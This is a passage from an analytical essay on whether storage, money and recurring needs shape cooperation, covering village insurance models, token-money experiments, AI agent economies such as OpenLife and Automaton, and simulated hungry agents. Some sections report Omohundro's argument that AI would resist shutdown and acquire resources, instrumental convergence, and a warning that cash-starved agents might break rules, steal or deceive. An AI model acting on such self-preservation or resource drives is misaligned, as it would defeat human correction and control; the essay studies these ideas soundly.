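In the *Second Treatise* (1689), the philosopher John Locke argued that people own what they gather by their labour, but only as much as they can use before it spoils. He held that anything more belongs to others, so a man who let venison rot had taken his neighbour's share and deserved punishment.

Locke thought a person could avoid wasting a surplus by giving it away, which he counted as using it, or by exchanging it for something that lasts. In his examples, a man barters plums that would rot in a week for nuts that keep for a year, and nuts for a piece of metal that he can keep all his life. The man may pile up as much metal as he likes, because owning a lot is wrong only if some of it goes to waste. On this account, money is a lasting thing that people agree to take in exchange for useful but perishable goods.

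Locke then imagined an island where a hundred families have far more land than they need but nothing both scarce and durable enough to serve as money. Nobody there has a reason to farm more than their family can eat or barter. Once the islanders have money, a farmer will start to enlarge his holdings.

Locke's argument is about property, and it gives no evidence that people shared more before they had money. It does explain how money raises c, the cost of giving, because an owner who gives away a surplus that would once have rotted now loses what a buyer would have paid for it. But money also creates a reason to trade, since the farmer who enlarges his holdings now produces food for other people. Locke adds that property is very unsafe where there is no government, and that people join together largely to protect it.

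### Insurance that nobody enforces

Villagers who help each other through bad harvests usually have no court that would make a lucky household pay. Economists call this *limited commitment*. As Ligon, Thomas and Worrall explain in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, households will break their promises if they gain more than they lose by doing so. Suppose a household has harvested y and should give t to a neighbour. It will do so only if

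u(y − t) + S ≥ u(y) + A.

Here u is the wellbeing the household gets from what it eats this season, S is the wellbeing it can expect in later seasons if it stays in the arrangement, and A, the future part of its fallback payoff, is what it can expect in those seasons if it leaves. This condition is the *participation constraint*. When Ligon and colleagues tested their model on data from Indian villages, it performed much better than a model in which households pool their risks completely, although it predicted more consumption by wealthier households than the data showed.

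Storage raises the right-hand side, because a household that leaves can save for its own bad seasons. An invented example shows how this can make everyone worse off. Each season, a coin toss decides which of two households harvests 5 sacks of grain and which harvests 1. Eating 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 sacks gives a household 40, 64, 80, 90 or 96 points of wellbeing. If the households divide the harvest equally, each eats 3 sacks and gets 80 points every season.

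Suppose first that grain doesn't keep, and that each season has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another. The lucky household gains 16 points now if it eats all 5 sacks. Afterwards it must live alone and will average 68 points a season, 12 fewer than before. It can expect 1.5 more seasons, so it would lose 18 points over that time and does better to share.

Now suppose that grain keeps for one season. The lucky household can leave, eat 4 sacks and store 1, which gains it 10 points now. Next season it will eat either 5 sacks or 2, for an average of 80 points, so it loses nothing. If it goes on storing a sack after every good harvest, it will average 72.5 points in later seasons, a loss of 7.5 per season. It can expect only 0.9 of those later seasons, so its total loss is 6.75 points, which is less than the 10 it gained, and it does better to leave. Storage therefore ends equal sharing,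 and if both households then live alone, each will average 72.5 points in the long run instead of 80.

With a 50 per cent chance of another season, the result is the opposite. The households wouldn't share equally even without storage, because leaving would gain them 16 points and lose them only 12. For two households living alone, storage raises the average from 68 to 72.5.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2000), in *Mutual Insurance, Individual Savings and Limited Commitment*, also found in a general model that better storage can raise or lower welfare. Savings can still help when every harvest fails at once, a benefit of storage that the example leaves out.

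The effect of storage also depends on who controls it. In *Efficient Risk Sharing with Limited Commitment and Storage*, Ábrahám and Laczó (2017) modelled private savings alongside a store owned by the group. A household that leaves the group loses access to the common store, as Suzuki explains in *Risk sharing with limited commitment and storage*, so this store makes staying more valuable without raising the fallback payoff. In the example, a household with private storage gains 3.25 points by leaving, so it would stay if leaving meant giving up a claim on a common store worth more than that.

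Ábrahám and Laczó found that perfect risk sharing eventually becomes self-enforcing if the return on storage exactly offsets people's impatience. *Mutual Savings and Ex-Ante Payments* (2005) concludes that much larger groups can remain stable if members save together and make some payments before they know who will be lucky. Without savings, such advance payments do little to keep people from leaving.

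Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. A lasting stock weakens mutual insurance when its owner can leave with it, but can strengthen that insurance when members own the stock jointly and anyone who leaves loses their share.

### What happens when people get savings

In *Informal Insurance, Social Capital and Savings Access*, Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2012) ran experimental games in rural South India in which pairs of villagers could insure each other against uncertain incomes, and gave only some players access to savings. Players transferred less to each other when they could save, as premise 2 predicts. On average, though, their consumption was steadier with savings than without, so their own savings more than made up for the help they lost. The harmful case in the model is possible, but it was not the typical result here.

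The effect of a partner also depended on social distance. In *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe games across 34 Indian villages in which they randomly assigned partners and whether anyone enforced their agreements. Socially close pairs cooperated even without enforcement, while distant pairs did not. Friends and relatives who cheat each other presumably lose more than future transfers in the game, which would make S larger for them. A rise in A is then less likely to end their cooperation.

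In a field experiment described in *The Effect of Savings Accounts on Interpersonal Financial Relationships*, Dupas, Keats and Robinson (2019) offered free bank accounts to a random subset of 885 households in rural Kenya. Households with accounts relied less on grown children and siblings living outside the village, but gave more support to neighbours and friends within it. The researchers also randomized which spouse received the offer and found no sign that the account harmed the other spouse.

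A trial in 19 Nepalese villages had a more clearly positive result. *The Interplay among Savings Accounts and Network-Based Financial Arrangements* (2023) used records of all informal loans and gifts between households before and after some of them were offered a savings account. The households offered accounts lent more and transferred more in total to other households, whether or not the recipients had also been offered accounts. The increase seemed to come mainly from households that already had more assets and more experience of formal finance.

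These trials are a problem for any simple version of premise 2. One explanation is that people with accounts, like the Agta with stored rice, lose less by giving. The Kenyan result suggests that savings can reduce both what a household loses by giving and its own need for help.

The trials can't show what would happen if people never needed help, because a farmer with a savings account can still fall ill or lose a whole harvest, and most accounts in poor villages would not cover many such losses. The Indian games are closer to the model because savings and transfers were alternative ways of dealing with the same risk, and transfers fell in those games.

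### Money as a record of help

Besides saving money, people can earn it by doing things for others and spend it on help from someone they have never met. Narayana Kocherlakota formalized this idea in *Money is Memory* (1996) by comparing economies where people hold tokens with economies where each person knows the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. Nobody can make a binding promise in either kind of economy. He proved that people with such a memory can achieve anything that people with money can, and sometimes more.

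In this theory, a coin is evidence that its owner once helped someone. Suppose a baker gives bread to a carpenter she will never see again and gets a coin for it. She can use the coin to pay a doctor who knows nothing about the carpenter. In Whitlock and colleagues' model of food sharing, a giver had to wait to be repaid until she was poor and the same partner was rich. With a coin, she only needs to find someone who has what she wants and will accept the coin.

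If money is merely a substitute for memory, people who can already cooperate have no use for it. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) tested this in *Money and Trust among Strangers* with 448 students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 32. In each round, half the players could help a randomly assigned partner. Helping reduced the helper's payoff from 8 points to 2 and raised the partner's from 8 to 20. Roles changed at random, and each round had a 93 per cent chance of being followed by another. In groups larger than two, players could not tell who their partner was. They could see how much help was given in the group, so they could in theory sustain full cooperation by helping for as long as everyone else did.

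Some groups also had tokens with no cash value. A player in need could offer one for help, and the other player could help for free, sell help for a token or refuse. The table gives the rates of helping that Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) report in *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*.

| Group size | Help without tokens | Help with tokens, when the player in need had one |
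|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 28.5% | 51.7% |

Players helped much less in larger groups without tokens, but group size made no significant difference once tokens were available. Tokens almost doubled the rate of helping among 32 strangers but reduced it in fixed pairs, where players could already repay each other directly.

Tokens also displaced free help. In groups without tokens, 45.6 per cent of the players who could help did so for free. Camera and colleagues found that only 13.9 per cent did so when tokens were in circulation but the player in need had none. When the player in need had a token, half of the potential helpers chose to sell their help and 44 per cent refused to help, so very few helped for free.

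The last column of the table therefore overstates the benefit of tokens. In groups of four, the player in need had no token in 39.5 per cent of meetings. If players gave free help in those meetings at the average rate of 13.9 per cent, the overall rate of helping was about 39 per cent, lower than the 49 per cent in groups without tokens. The same assumptions give about 37 per cent in groups of 32, which is still higher than the 28.5 per cent without tokens.

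Money also made people more willing to deal with strangers. In *Money and the Scale of Cooperation* (2015), Bigoni and colleagues let 384 students choose between a fixed partner and a large group in which full cooperation would earn them 50 per cent more surplus. Participants chose the large group 55.8 per cent of the time when tokens were available and 39.3 per cent when they were not. Free help again became rare when tokens were available. In the practice games, players helped someone without a token in 18.3 per cent of cases, compared with 59.7 per cent in games that had no tokens.

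### Why a token has to be scarce

*Money is more than memory* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) compared tokens with a simple public record. Players in groups of eight took turns being able to help. When one helped, the helper lost 6 points and the other player gained 16. By the c/b rule, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 6/16, or 0.375. The actual chance was 0.75 after a fixed opening period.

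In the groups with a record, the computer raised a player's balance by one each time the player helped and lowered it by one each time the player received help. Partners saw only whether the balance was above zero. Players could thus copy monetary trade exactly by helping only when their own balance was zero or less and their partner's was positive.

By the fifth and last game, players helped in 47 per cent of meetings with neither the record nor tokens, 60 per cent with the record and 72 per cent with tokens. Among players who had taken part in an earlier session, the figures were 29, 55 and 95 per cent. Habit is unlikely to explain the success of tokens, because in the first game groups with tokens cooperated less than groups without them.

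The difference seems to come from what happened to people who refused to help. With the record, others often kept helping players whose balances were zero or negative, so free riders could run up large debts and still earn the most. With tokens, a player who refused to help soon had nothing to pay with, and frequent refusers earned the least. When Bigoni and colleagues let players create tokens whenever they ran out, cooperation fell below its level with the record.

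However, this test used a very coarse memory. Bigoni and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which groups of four could see each other's identities and past actions. These groups cooperated 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 per cent for anonymous groups. People who know each other well may have little need for tokens, as Kocherlakota's theory implies.

Too many tokens can also remove the reason to help. In a further experiment, Bigoni and colleagues gave each of 48 students five tokens at the start, ten times the usual supply. Players needed help only every other round, so five tokens could pay for help over ten rounds, but they could expect only three more rounds once the fixed period ended. A player with that many tokens has little reason to earn another, and the students did not develop a custom of trading tokens for help.

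This is premise 2 applied to money. The tokens were equally durable in all these experiments, but they encouraged players to help only when the players expected to run out of them. Durable tokens are compatible with cooperation as long as their owners keep needing to earn more. An agent that has saved enough to pay for everything it will ever want is in the same position as the players with five tokens.

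### Needing partners and needing people

Buying help also differs from insurance, such as a lucky forager sharing meat with whoever is hungry, because bought help goes to whoever can pay. If everyone takes turns and helps when asked, the people who need help can often pay for it. But someone with a long run of bad luck will run out of tokens just when she most needs help, and by then her neighbours may have lost the habit of helping for free.

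That loss may be smaller in real communities than in a laboratory. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* cites several studies in which people from societies more involved in markets made more generous offers in experimental games. These are correlations, so trade may have made people more generous, or generous people may have found it easier to trade. Either way, using money every day does not seem to stop people from being generous.

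Money also leaves its owner more dependent on others than stored food does. A household with a full granary could leave its neighbours and eat for a year, but one with a chest of gold would have to find someone else to sell it food, because gold, as Locke put it, "has its value only from the consent of Men". Savings in money therefore make any one partner easier to replace, but their owner still needs other people to produce and sell goods. Such savings weaken cooperation most between people who had relied on each other for insurance, and extend it most between strangers who could not otherwise have trusted each other to return a favour.

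## Whether artificial agents can store value and live without recurring needs

Premise 3 is that artificial agents can store value without loss and have no recurring needs. An AI agent's money lasts as well as a person's, but the agent can't use it unless somebody keeps supplying electricity and processors.

### What an agent can keep

An agent can accumulate a *stock*, such as money, but a *flow*, such as an hour of computing time, disappears if nobody uses it when it arrives. The table sorts the main things an agent might hold.

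| Holding | Stock or flow | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Stock | Inflation reduces it, usually slowly |
| Data | Stock | Copies don't wear out, but facts about prices, people or software go out of date |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Stock | Better models replace them |
| Accounts and licences | Stock | The provider can withdraw them |
| Processors | Stock | They wear out, and newer ones do more work for the same electricity |
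| Computing time and bandwidth | Flow | An unused hour is gone |
| Electricity | Flow | Batteries can store it, at some loss |
| Human attention | Flow | Nobody can save a reader's hour, though a good reputation may attract readers later |

Computing power is hard to store. Large cloud companies have recently depreciated their servers over about five or six years, so an agent that wanted to compute in 20 years would do better to save money than to buy processors now. Like a forager with too much meat, an agent with spare computing time could give it away and hope for help when it is busier.

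AI agents seem to hold on to money. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), 100 language-model agents worked shifts, ran businesses and bought food in a simulated town based on part of Pokhara, Nepal. After one simulated day, 20 agents chosen at random each received 5,000 rupees. At the end of the two-week run, they still held 96.7 per cent of it, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

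The agents that Regmi and colleagues call savers may simply have been inactive. Those that owned businesses hardly ever changed their prices, even when tourist spending rose sharply. Replacing the underlying language model changed every outcome the researchers measured, so the result may not apply to AI agents in general.

Outside simulations, the money and other property an AI agent controls usually belong to a person or company, because the law generally does not treat the agent as a legal person that can own property. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. They report that an agent cannot obtain an identity, a wallet or standing on its own, so people had to create the agents' accounts.

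An agent's savings may be less durable than they look. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each week that the operator takes the money or a provider closes the account. The agent would then have about a 7 per cent chance (0.95⁵²) of still having its savings after a year. Theft can make a rodent's stored nuts perishable in the same way.

### Running costs and hunger

The OpenLife agents also had something like a need to eat. Their software deducts the cost of each call to a language model from a fixed budget, and Masumori and colleagues treat an empty budget as death. They report that the agents responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy. Early on, the software woke one agent, which later named itself sami, every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

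The agent's blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) reports a budget of $30 a day and one paid job, building a bot for a client. One writing platform banned the agent, another suspended it, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids. The agent spent about 47 times what it earned, so other people must have paid nearly all its costs.

Running costs may have given the agents a reason to seek partners. Masumori and colleagues describe a shift from mass posting towards building relationships, and sami asks readers of its blog to buy its essays and share its work. But nobody can tell how much of the change in behaviour the budget caused, because the deployment was not a controlled experiment. The researchers had removed a default instruction against self-preservation, and they kept changing the software during the run, often at the agents' request.

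*Automaton* is an open-source template for agents that pay for their own computing. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, software in each agent monitors its wallet balance, and the agent shuts down if it doesn't earn enough to keep running. COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* warns that an agent close to running out of money might break its stated rules to find income. Need could therefore lead an agent to steal or deceive instead of cooperating.

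Running costs also differ from a vampire bat's hunger, because an agent that can't pay them can stop without dying. If somebody keeps a copy of its software and memory, it can resume years later. "Death" in OpenLife is a rule the researchers chose. Computing time is a recurring need for an agent that has to act every day, such as one that runs a shop, but much less so for an agent that can wait.

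An agent with enough savings could also cover its running costs permanently. At $30 a day, sami costs $10,950 a year to run. A fund of about $274,000 that earned 4 per cent a year after inflation could pay that indefinitely if the price of computing stayed the same. The agent would still need people to honour its investments and sell it computing time, but it would not need any particular partner.

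Many AI agents run for a single task and then stop. An agent that books a flight, for example, has no recurring needs and no savings. It doesn't pay its own bills, and it carries nothing over to the next job unless its operator gives it a memory. If it finishes with ten minutes of computing time to spare, it loses nothing by giving them to another agent, but it won't be running when that agent could return the favour. Its reasons to cooperate have to come from its instructions, or from an operator that will still be around to benefit later.

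### What happens when a budget can run out

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, worked out how the threat of running out affects an agent's choices. In their model, the agent starts with a budget and chooses one action in each of a fixed number of rounds. Each action brings a gain or a loss, which changes the budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops for good. The agent tries to maximize its total gains, and the value of an action is the sum of two parts:

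value = expected gain now, with losses capped at the budget + expected gains in later rounds, counting only the cases in which the agent survives.

The agent can't lose more than it has, which encourages gambling, but the possibility of later gains encourages caution. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that is equally likely to pay $10 or cost $10. The gold coin is therefore worth nothing on average.

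An agent with $1 and three rounds to play should start with gold. Its expected final wealth is then about $6.88, compared with $6.50 if it starts with silver, because losing the toss costs it only the $1 it has. With ten rounds to play, it should start with silver, which gives it $11 compared with $10 for gold. Bankruptcy would now cost it nine more rounds. (The ten-round figures follow from the rules of the game, and the paper does not report them.)

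An agent with a large enough budget can ignore the danger of running out of money and choose whatever pays best on average. The proof by Jarne Ornia and colleagues implies that it needs no more than the worst possible loss in a round multiplied by the number of rounds left, which is $100 in the ten-round game, because that would cover all its losses for the rest of the task.

An agent in this model can go broke, but it has no recurring costs. Its budget falls only when a choice turns out badly, so an agent that always chooses silver gets richer every round. If running the agent also cost $2 a round, the income from silver would not cover it, and the agent would have to gamble, draw on its savings or find help.

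The model also has only one agent, so it can't show whether an agent short of money would help others. But it suggests that such an agent could be an unreliable partner near the end of a task. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that raising the penalty for a bad outcome doesn't deter an agent with a small budget, because the agent can't lose more than that budget. The threat of losing a partner's future help is also weak when few rounds remain.

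Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried the coin game on five language models, mainly as an illustration. With ten rounds to play, all five chose silver. With three rounds, the three models designed to reason at length chose gold if they had time to think and silver if the prompt told them to answer quickly. The other two still chose silver. All five models are now old, and choosing a coin is far simpler than managing a real budget. The theory assumes one resource, known odds and perfect rationality.

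### Why an agent might want more than it needs

An agent that can store something has a reason to do so only if having more will be useful later. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. It can also play better with more computing power. More generally, space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal.

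*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that agents will prefer to acquire resources early, because they can then use them for longer and keep them from others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used a general version of this argument to suggest that AI far more capable than people could be catastrophic. His thesis of *instrumental convergence* is that the same means, including resources, are useful for a wide range of goals. This can hold even if each extra unit of a resource is worth less than the one before. If machines can build more machines with very little effort, even a tiny benefit can justify building them. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep using resources to recount them, because each count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded.

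Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis, supposing that an agent's desires are random. Gallow found that rationality then favours choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve the agent's present desires. But such an agent is not more likely than not to make choices that gain it resources, Gallow concluded. One objection is that the models contain no actions comparable to gathering resources, which puts an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later.

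Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to acquire computing power, but not necessarily to avoid other agents. It could buy it, earn it by helping someone or steal it. Omohundro worries that the robot has no reason of its own to care whom it harms, so it would choose whichever method took the fewest resources and carried the least risk. A designer could instead give it a bounded goal, such as winning ten games, although researchers have had to test whether language models respect such limits.

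### Saving energy for a colder universe

The largest store that anyone has proposed for an artificial agent would last more than a trillion years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, considered a civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible. Under a physical rule called Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information takes at least

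E = kT ln 2

joules of energy, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. A computer at half the temperature can therefore erase twice as many bits with the same energy.

The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, its temperature will level off at a value roughly 10^30 times lower, so a joule saved until then could power about 10^30 times as much computation. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that early alien civilizations may have gathered what they needed and gone dormant until the universe cools, which would explain why nobody has seen them. Advanced minds could pause themselves, so the wait might feel like an instant.

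Even this store loses some of its value, because machines and data slowly decay and correcting the errors uses energy. Waiting also eventually stops being worthwhile, because the universe has a lowest temperature. Sandberg and colleagues note that errors stop depending on temperature at about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. A civilization that started computing then would gain a factor of only about 300 million over starting today.

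The proposal also assumes that the civilization's members all agree to leave the energy alone, and that the civilization can hold its territory against any others that want to take the energy. Saving on this scale would therefore need a great deal of cooperation, or enough force to make up for its absence.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics. They argue that a computer uses up order rather than energy. To erase a bit, it has to move some disorder elsewhere, but not necessarily into the background radiation. The universe is full of hot objects near cold ones, and such a system can absorb one bit of disorder for every bit it is short of complete disorder. It can do this as well now as later, so the outside temperature doesn't matter.

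On this view, a civilization has no reason to wait while it can still reach matter it doesn't control, or still has order left to use in the matter it does. The cooling of the universe gives it another reason to take control of matter, even matter that would otherwise be useless.

If Bennett and colleagues are right, keeping energy brings no special benefit for a very long time. The two papers disagree mainly about when to use resources, so neither gives an ambitious agent a reason to stop acquiring them. Access to distant matter is perishable, because the expansion of the universe will eventually carry most of it out of reach. An agent that wanted as much as possible would have to collect it quickly, however long it planned to wait before using it.

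### Whether rich AI systems would want less

The Fermi paradox is that habitable planets seem common, yet nobody has found signs of other civilizations. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, proposes that advanced AI systems may go undetected because they have enough resources. Vallstrom argues that evolution often favours cooperation, that AI systems that evolve will face the same pressure, and that because of diminishing returns, the rich lose little by giving or trading resources away. AI systems should therefore become more cooperative as they grow richer, and may have no reason to colonize whole galaxies.

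The evidence for diminishing returns comes from people. Vallstrom cites findings that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, that using more resources adds little to wellbeing in many rich countries, and that research productivity is falling. None of this measures the returns to an AI, which could run copies of itself in ten data centres at once, while a person can sleep in only one house at a time.

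An AI's goal determines whether it gets diminishing returns from more resources. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, another tonne of steel is worth the same to it whether it already has one tonne or a million. If it wants to solve a puzzle in which each further step doubles the work, doubling its computing power gets it only one step further. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the value a civilization can produce always rises with its resources, possibly more than proportionally.

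Diminishing returns also give Vallstrom's argument less support than it needs. If an agent's benefit is the natural logarithm of its wealth, an agent with 1,000 units that gives one away loses about 0.001, while a recipient whose wealth rises from 1 unit to 2 gains about 0.69. In the c/b rule, the benefit b is then nearly 700 times the cost c. But if the rich agent never becomes poor, getting a unit back would also be worth only about 0.001 to it.

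A logarithm also never levels off completely. Each doubling of wealth brings the same benefit as the one before, so the agent keeps expanding as long as that benefit exceeds what it must give up to double its wealth again. With diminishing returns, a rich agent can therefore lose little by giving and still want more.

Vallstrom's evidence that wealth makes people more cooperative is mixed. In one study, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But in experiments where one person divides a sum and the other has no say, the share given away falls as the sum grows. In some experiments, people are also more willing to lie when they can gain more by it. Vallstrom's own simulations produce larger offers under diminishing returns, but the program matches players by how cooperative they have been, so a generous player can get a better partner.

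Vallstrom's argument extends from evolved animals to AI only if AI systems come to evolve under pressures like those on living things, instead of being selected by developers and customers. Even then, evolution could favour expansion, since a lineage that settles more planets leaves more copies of itself. Vallstrom answers that animals generally don't reproduce as fast as they could, and that lack of space prevents colonies from multiplying exponentially for long. But slower growth could still fill a galaxy. Vallstrom estimates that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the Milky Way in about 500,000 years.

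The lack of visible aliens can't settle the question, because observers would expect to see none whether aliens were hoarding energy, were satisfied with what they had, or did not exist.

### Agents that fit premise 3

Premise 3 would be true, or nearly so, of an agent that controls a reserve no owner or rival can take, and that can either pause without harm or live on the income from that reserve. None of the deployed agents described above meets these conditions. The OpenLife agents live on an allowance, agents built on *Automaton* have to keep earning, and agents that run for a single task have nothing to save. An agent with its own secure fund would come much closer, especially if the law let it own the fund.

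Such agents could still behave very differently depending on their goals. An agent with a bounded goal might have far more than it could use, and could give some away without wanting anything in return. An agent with an open-ended goal would part with its stock less readily, but it would always have a use for what other agents could sell it. It would therefore have a stronger incentive to trade, at least while trading takes fewer resources than taking what it wants by force.

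## Simulated agents that must eat

In a simulation, a researcher can switch hunger on or off and leave everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with bats or villagers. Many of these simulations use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually chooses the more rewarding actions more often.

Simulated agents that must eat have shared food when their designers made an agent's hunger depend partly on its partner's, but not when each agent responded only to its own hunger. They have learned to trade when each could supply something the other could not easily get alone.

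### Need, observation and coupling

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, modelled a task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the *possessor*, always has food. The other, the *partner*, has none and can't act. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, and it stays there until it eats. The possessor must choose at each step between eating the food and passing it to the partner, and whichever agent gets the food returns to or stays at high energy. A run lasts up to 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent stays at low energy for ten steps in a row.

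The possessor's reward is the fall in its need since the previous step. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor and ran each 20 times. In two versions, they *coupled* the agents by adding half of the partner's need to the possessor's own.

| Version | Sees the partner's state | Partner's need adds to its own | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own need only | No | No | To eat, and rarely pass food |
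| Observation | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Coupling | No | Yes | To pass food often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Both | Yes | Yes | To pass food more often when the partner was hungry |

Both agents survived for long periods only in the two coupled versions.

A short calculation from the rules of the task shows why. Suppose the possessor has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the possessor passes the food, it runs a 10 per cent risk of hunger that eating would have prevented, while its partner's hunger ends for certain. If one agent's hunger counts as 1, passing adds an expected 0.1 to the possessor's hunger and removes 1 from the partner's. A possessor with no coupling gives the partner's hunger a weight of zero, so it does best to eat even when it can see that the partner is hungry. With a coupling weight of 0.5, the partner's relief counts as 0.5, which is five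 times the possessor's expected loss. The coupling weight corresponds to relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

Yoshida and Man also tested a harder task, in which the food is at one end of a row of five squares and the partner is trapped at the other. Here each agent has a *homeostatic goal*, which means it tries to keep its energy near a target, and too much is as bad as too little. Energy falls by 0.003 a step, a piece of food adds 0.1, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes more than 1 above or below its target.

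In a later version of this task, in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the possessor also had to infer its partner's hunger from outward signs, which it did by learning how its own signs varied with its own hunger. Possessors with observation but no coupling kept both agents alive for about 350 steps on average. A partner that started at its target and never ate would starve after 333 steps, so these possessors probably gave almost nothing. The average was 2,147 steps with coupling alone and 2,625 or 2,812 with both, depending on how the possessor received the information. The margins of error were about 400 to 560 steps, so it isn't clear that observation added much to survival.

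Without coupling, the possessor did not learn to share, even though it had enough food and time to do so. It needed a meal only about every 33 steps, and it could fetch one for its partner and return in ten. It also had no better use for spare food, since overeating is harmful, so it would have lost almost nothing by giving some away. A surplus that is worth little to its holder meets only half of premise 1.

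Coupling does not guarantee help either. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) built a simpler agent that plans ahead instead of learning and scores each plan only by its own predicted internal state. In a one-step task, the possessor starts with one piece of food and an energy of 0.55, and its partner starts with an energy of 0.20. Eating the food leaves the possessor with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19, while passing it leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. The possessor eats unless the coupling weight is above about 0.91, which means the partner's distress has to count for almost as much as its own.

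In Sanyal's longer task, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. When living and moving used little energy, it did so at every coupling weight tested from 0.25 upwards. When they used a medium or high amount, it never rescued the partner, even at a weight of 1. Greater hunger therefore went with less help, but the result does not isolate the effect of hunger, because the harsher settings increased the energy used by both living and moving and also changed how much energy food provided.

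Sanyal also gave some coupled agents a false signal of their partner's energy, and they stopped helping, so helping depended on accurate information as well as on coupling. As Sanyal acknowledges, the failure of observation alone to produce helping is less informative in this model. With a coupling weight of zero, information about the partner did not enter the agent's score, so it could not have affected the agent's choice.

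### Partners who cannot repay

In most of these tasks the partner can never feed the possessor, so the possessor can't gain from reciprocity. In Yoshida and Man's experiments the run ends if the partner starves, but this gives a well-fed possessor no reason to keep the partner alive. Reward comes only from changes in need, so a possessor that stays well fed earns nothing by living longer. In Sanyal's model, the partner's death does not end the run. These results show that hunger does not by itself lead an agent to feed another, but they don't show whether an agent would feed a partner that could later feed it.

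In Yoshida and Man's third task, two agents roam an open field, and either can collect food and give it to the other. At each step, each agent has a 0.05 per cent chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until its partner feeds it. Help could therefore save an agent's life, but the agents still learned to help only when Yoshida and Man coupled them.

The agents may have discounted future rewards too heavily for reciprocity to develop. An agent that helps now will wait about 2,000 steps, on average, for its own next accident, and the learning method discounts rewards by 1 per cent for each step of delay. Even if the partner were certain to return the favour, a rescue at the next accident would be worth only about 5 per cent of a rescue now. By the c/b rule, helping would be worthwhile only if the benefit were more than about 20 times the cost. The agents would also have had to learn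 the link between two events thousands of steps apart. This task is therefore a weak test of reciprocity, although it shows that mutual vulnerability isn't always enough to produce helping.

Coupling changes an agent's goals, so it creates a disposition to help rather than an incentive in the sense of the four premises. This disposition doesn't depend on the helper's own hunger. If the possessor never needed food, it would lose nothing by giving food away, and any positive coupling weight would be enough to make it feed a hungry partner. A designer could therefore use coupling to make an agent without recurring needs helpful, provided the coupling survived further training.

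### How hunger helped agents discover trade

Two older experiments let agents exchange food. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), half of the agents were apple farmers and half were banana farmers. An apple farmer could pick apples easily but had only a 5 per cent chance per step of picking ripe bananas. It earned 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers had the opposite abilities and rewards. An agent that ate nothing for 30 steps began to lose 1 point per step.

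The agents learned to barter, but when Johanson and colleagues removed the hunger penalty, trade almost disappeared. Trade was still just as profitable, and the agents that did trade had quickly learned to avoid going hungry, so the result doesn't show that agents without hunger have less reason to cooperate. Hunger mattered because it led agents early in training to carry spare fruit, which they could offer to others and so learn that trade benefited them. Without the penalty, they ate their fruit almost at once and had little left to offer. They also spent more time looking for the fruit they preferred, which was hard for them to pick and which they had no reason to trade away.

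In another version, Johanson and colleagues again removed hunger but prevented farmers from picking the other kind of fruit. Trade then emerged, though more slowly. Dependence on what others produce can therefore support trade without hunger, which counts against premise 4. The fruit in this model doesn't spoil, and keeping a stock of it made trade more likely because agents needed something to exchange.

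The agents' trade relied on a mechanism that swapped the goods simultaneously, so neither side could cheat. When Johanson and colleagues limited the agents to dropping fruit or handing it over, they soon stopped doing either. An agent that gave something away had no assurance of getting anything back.

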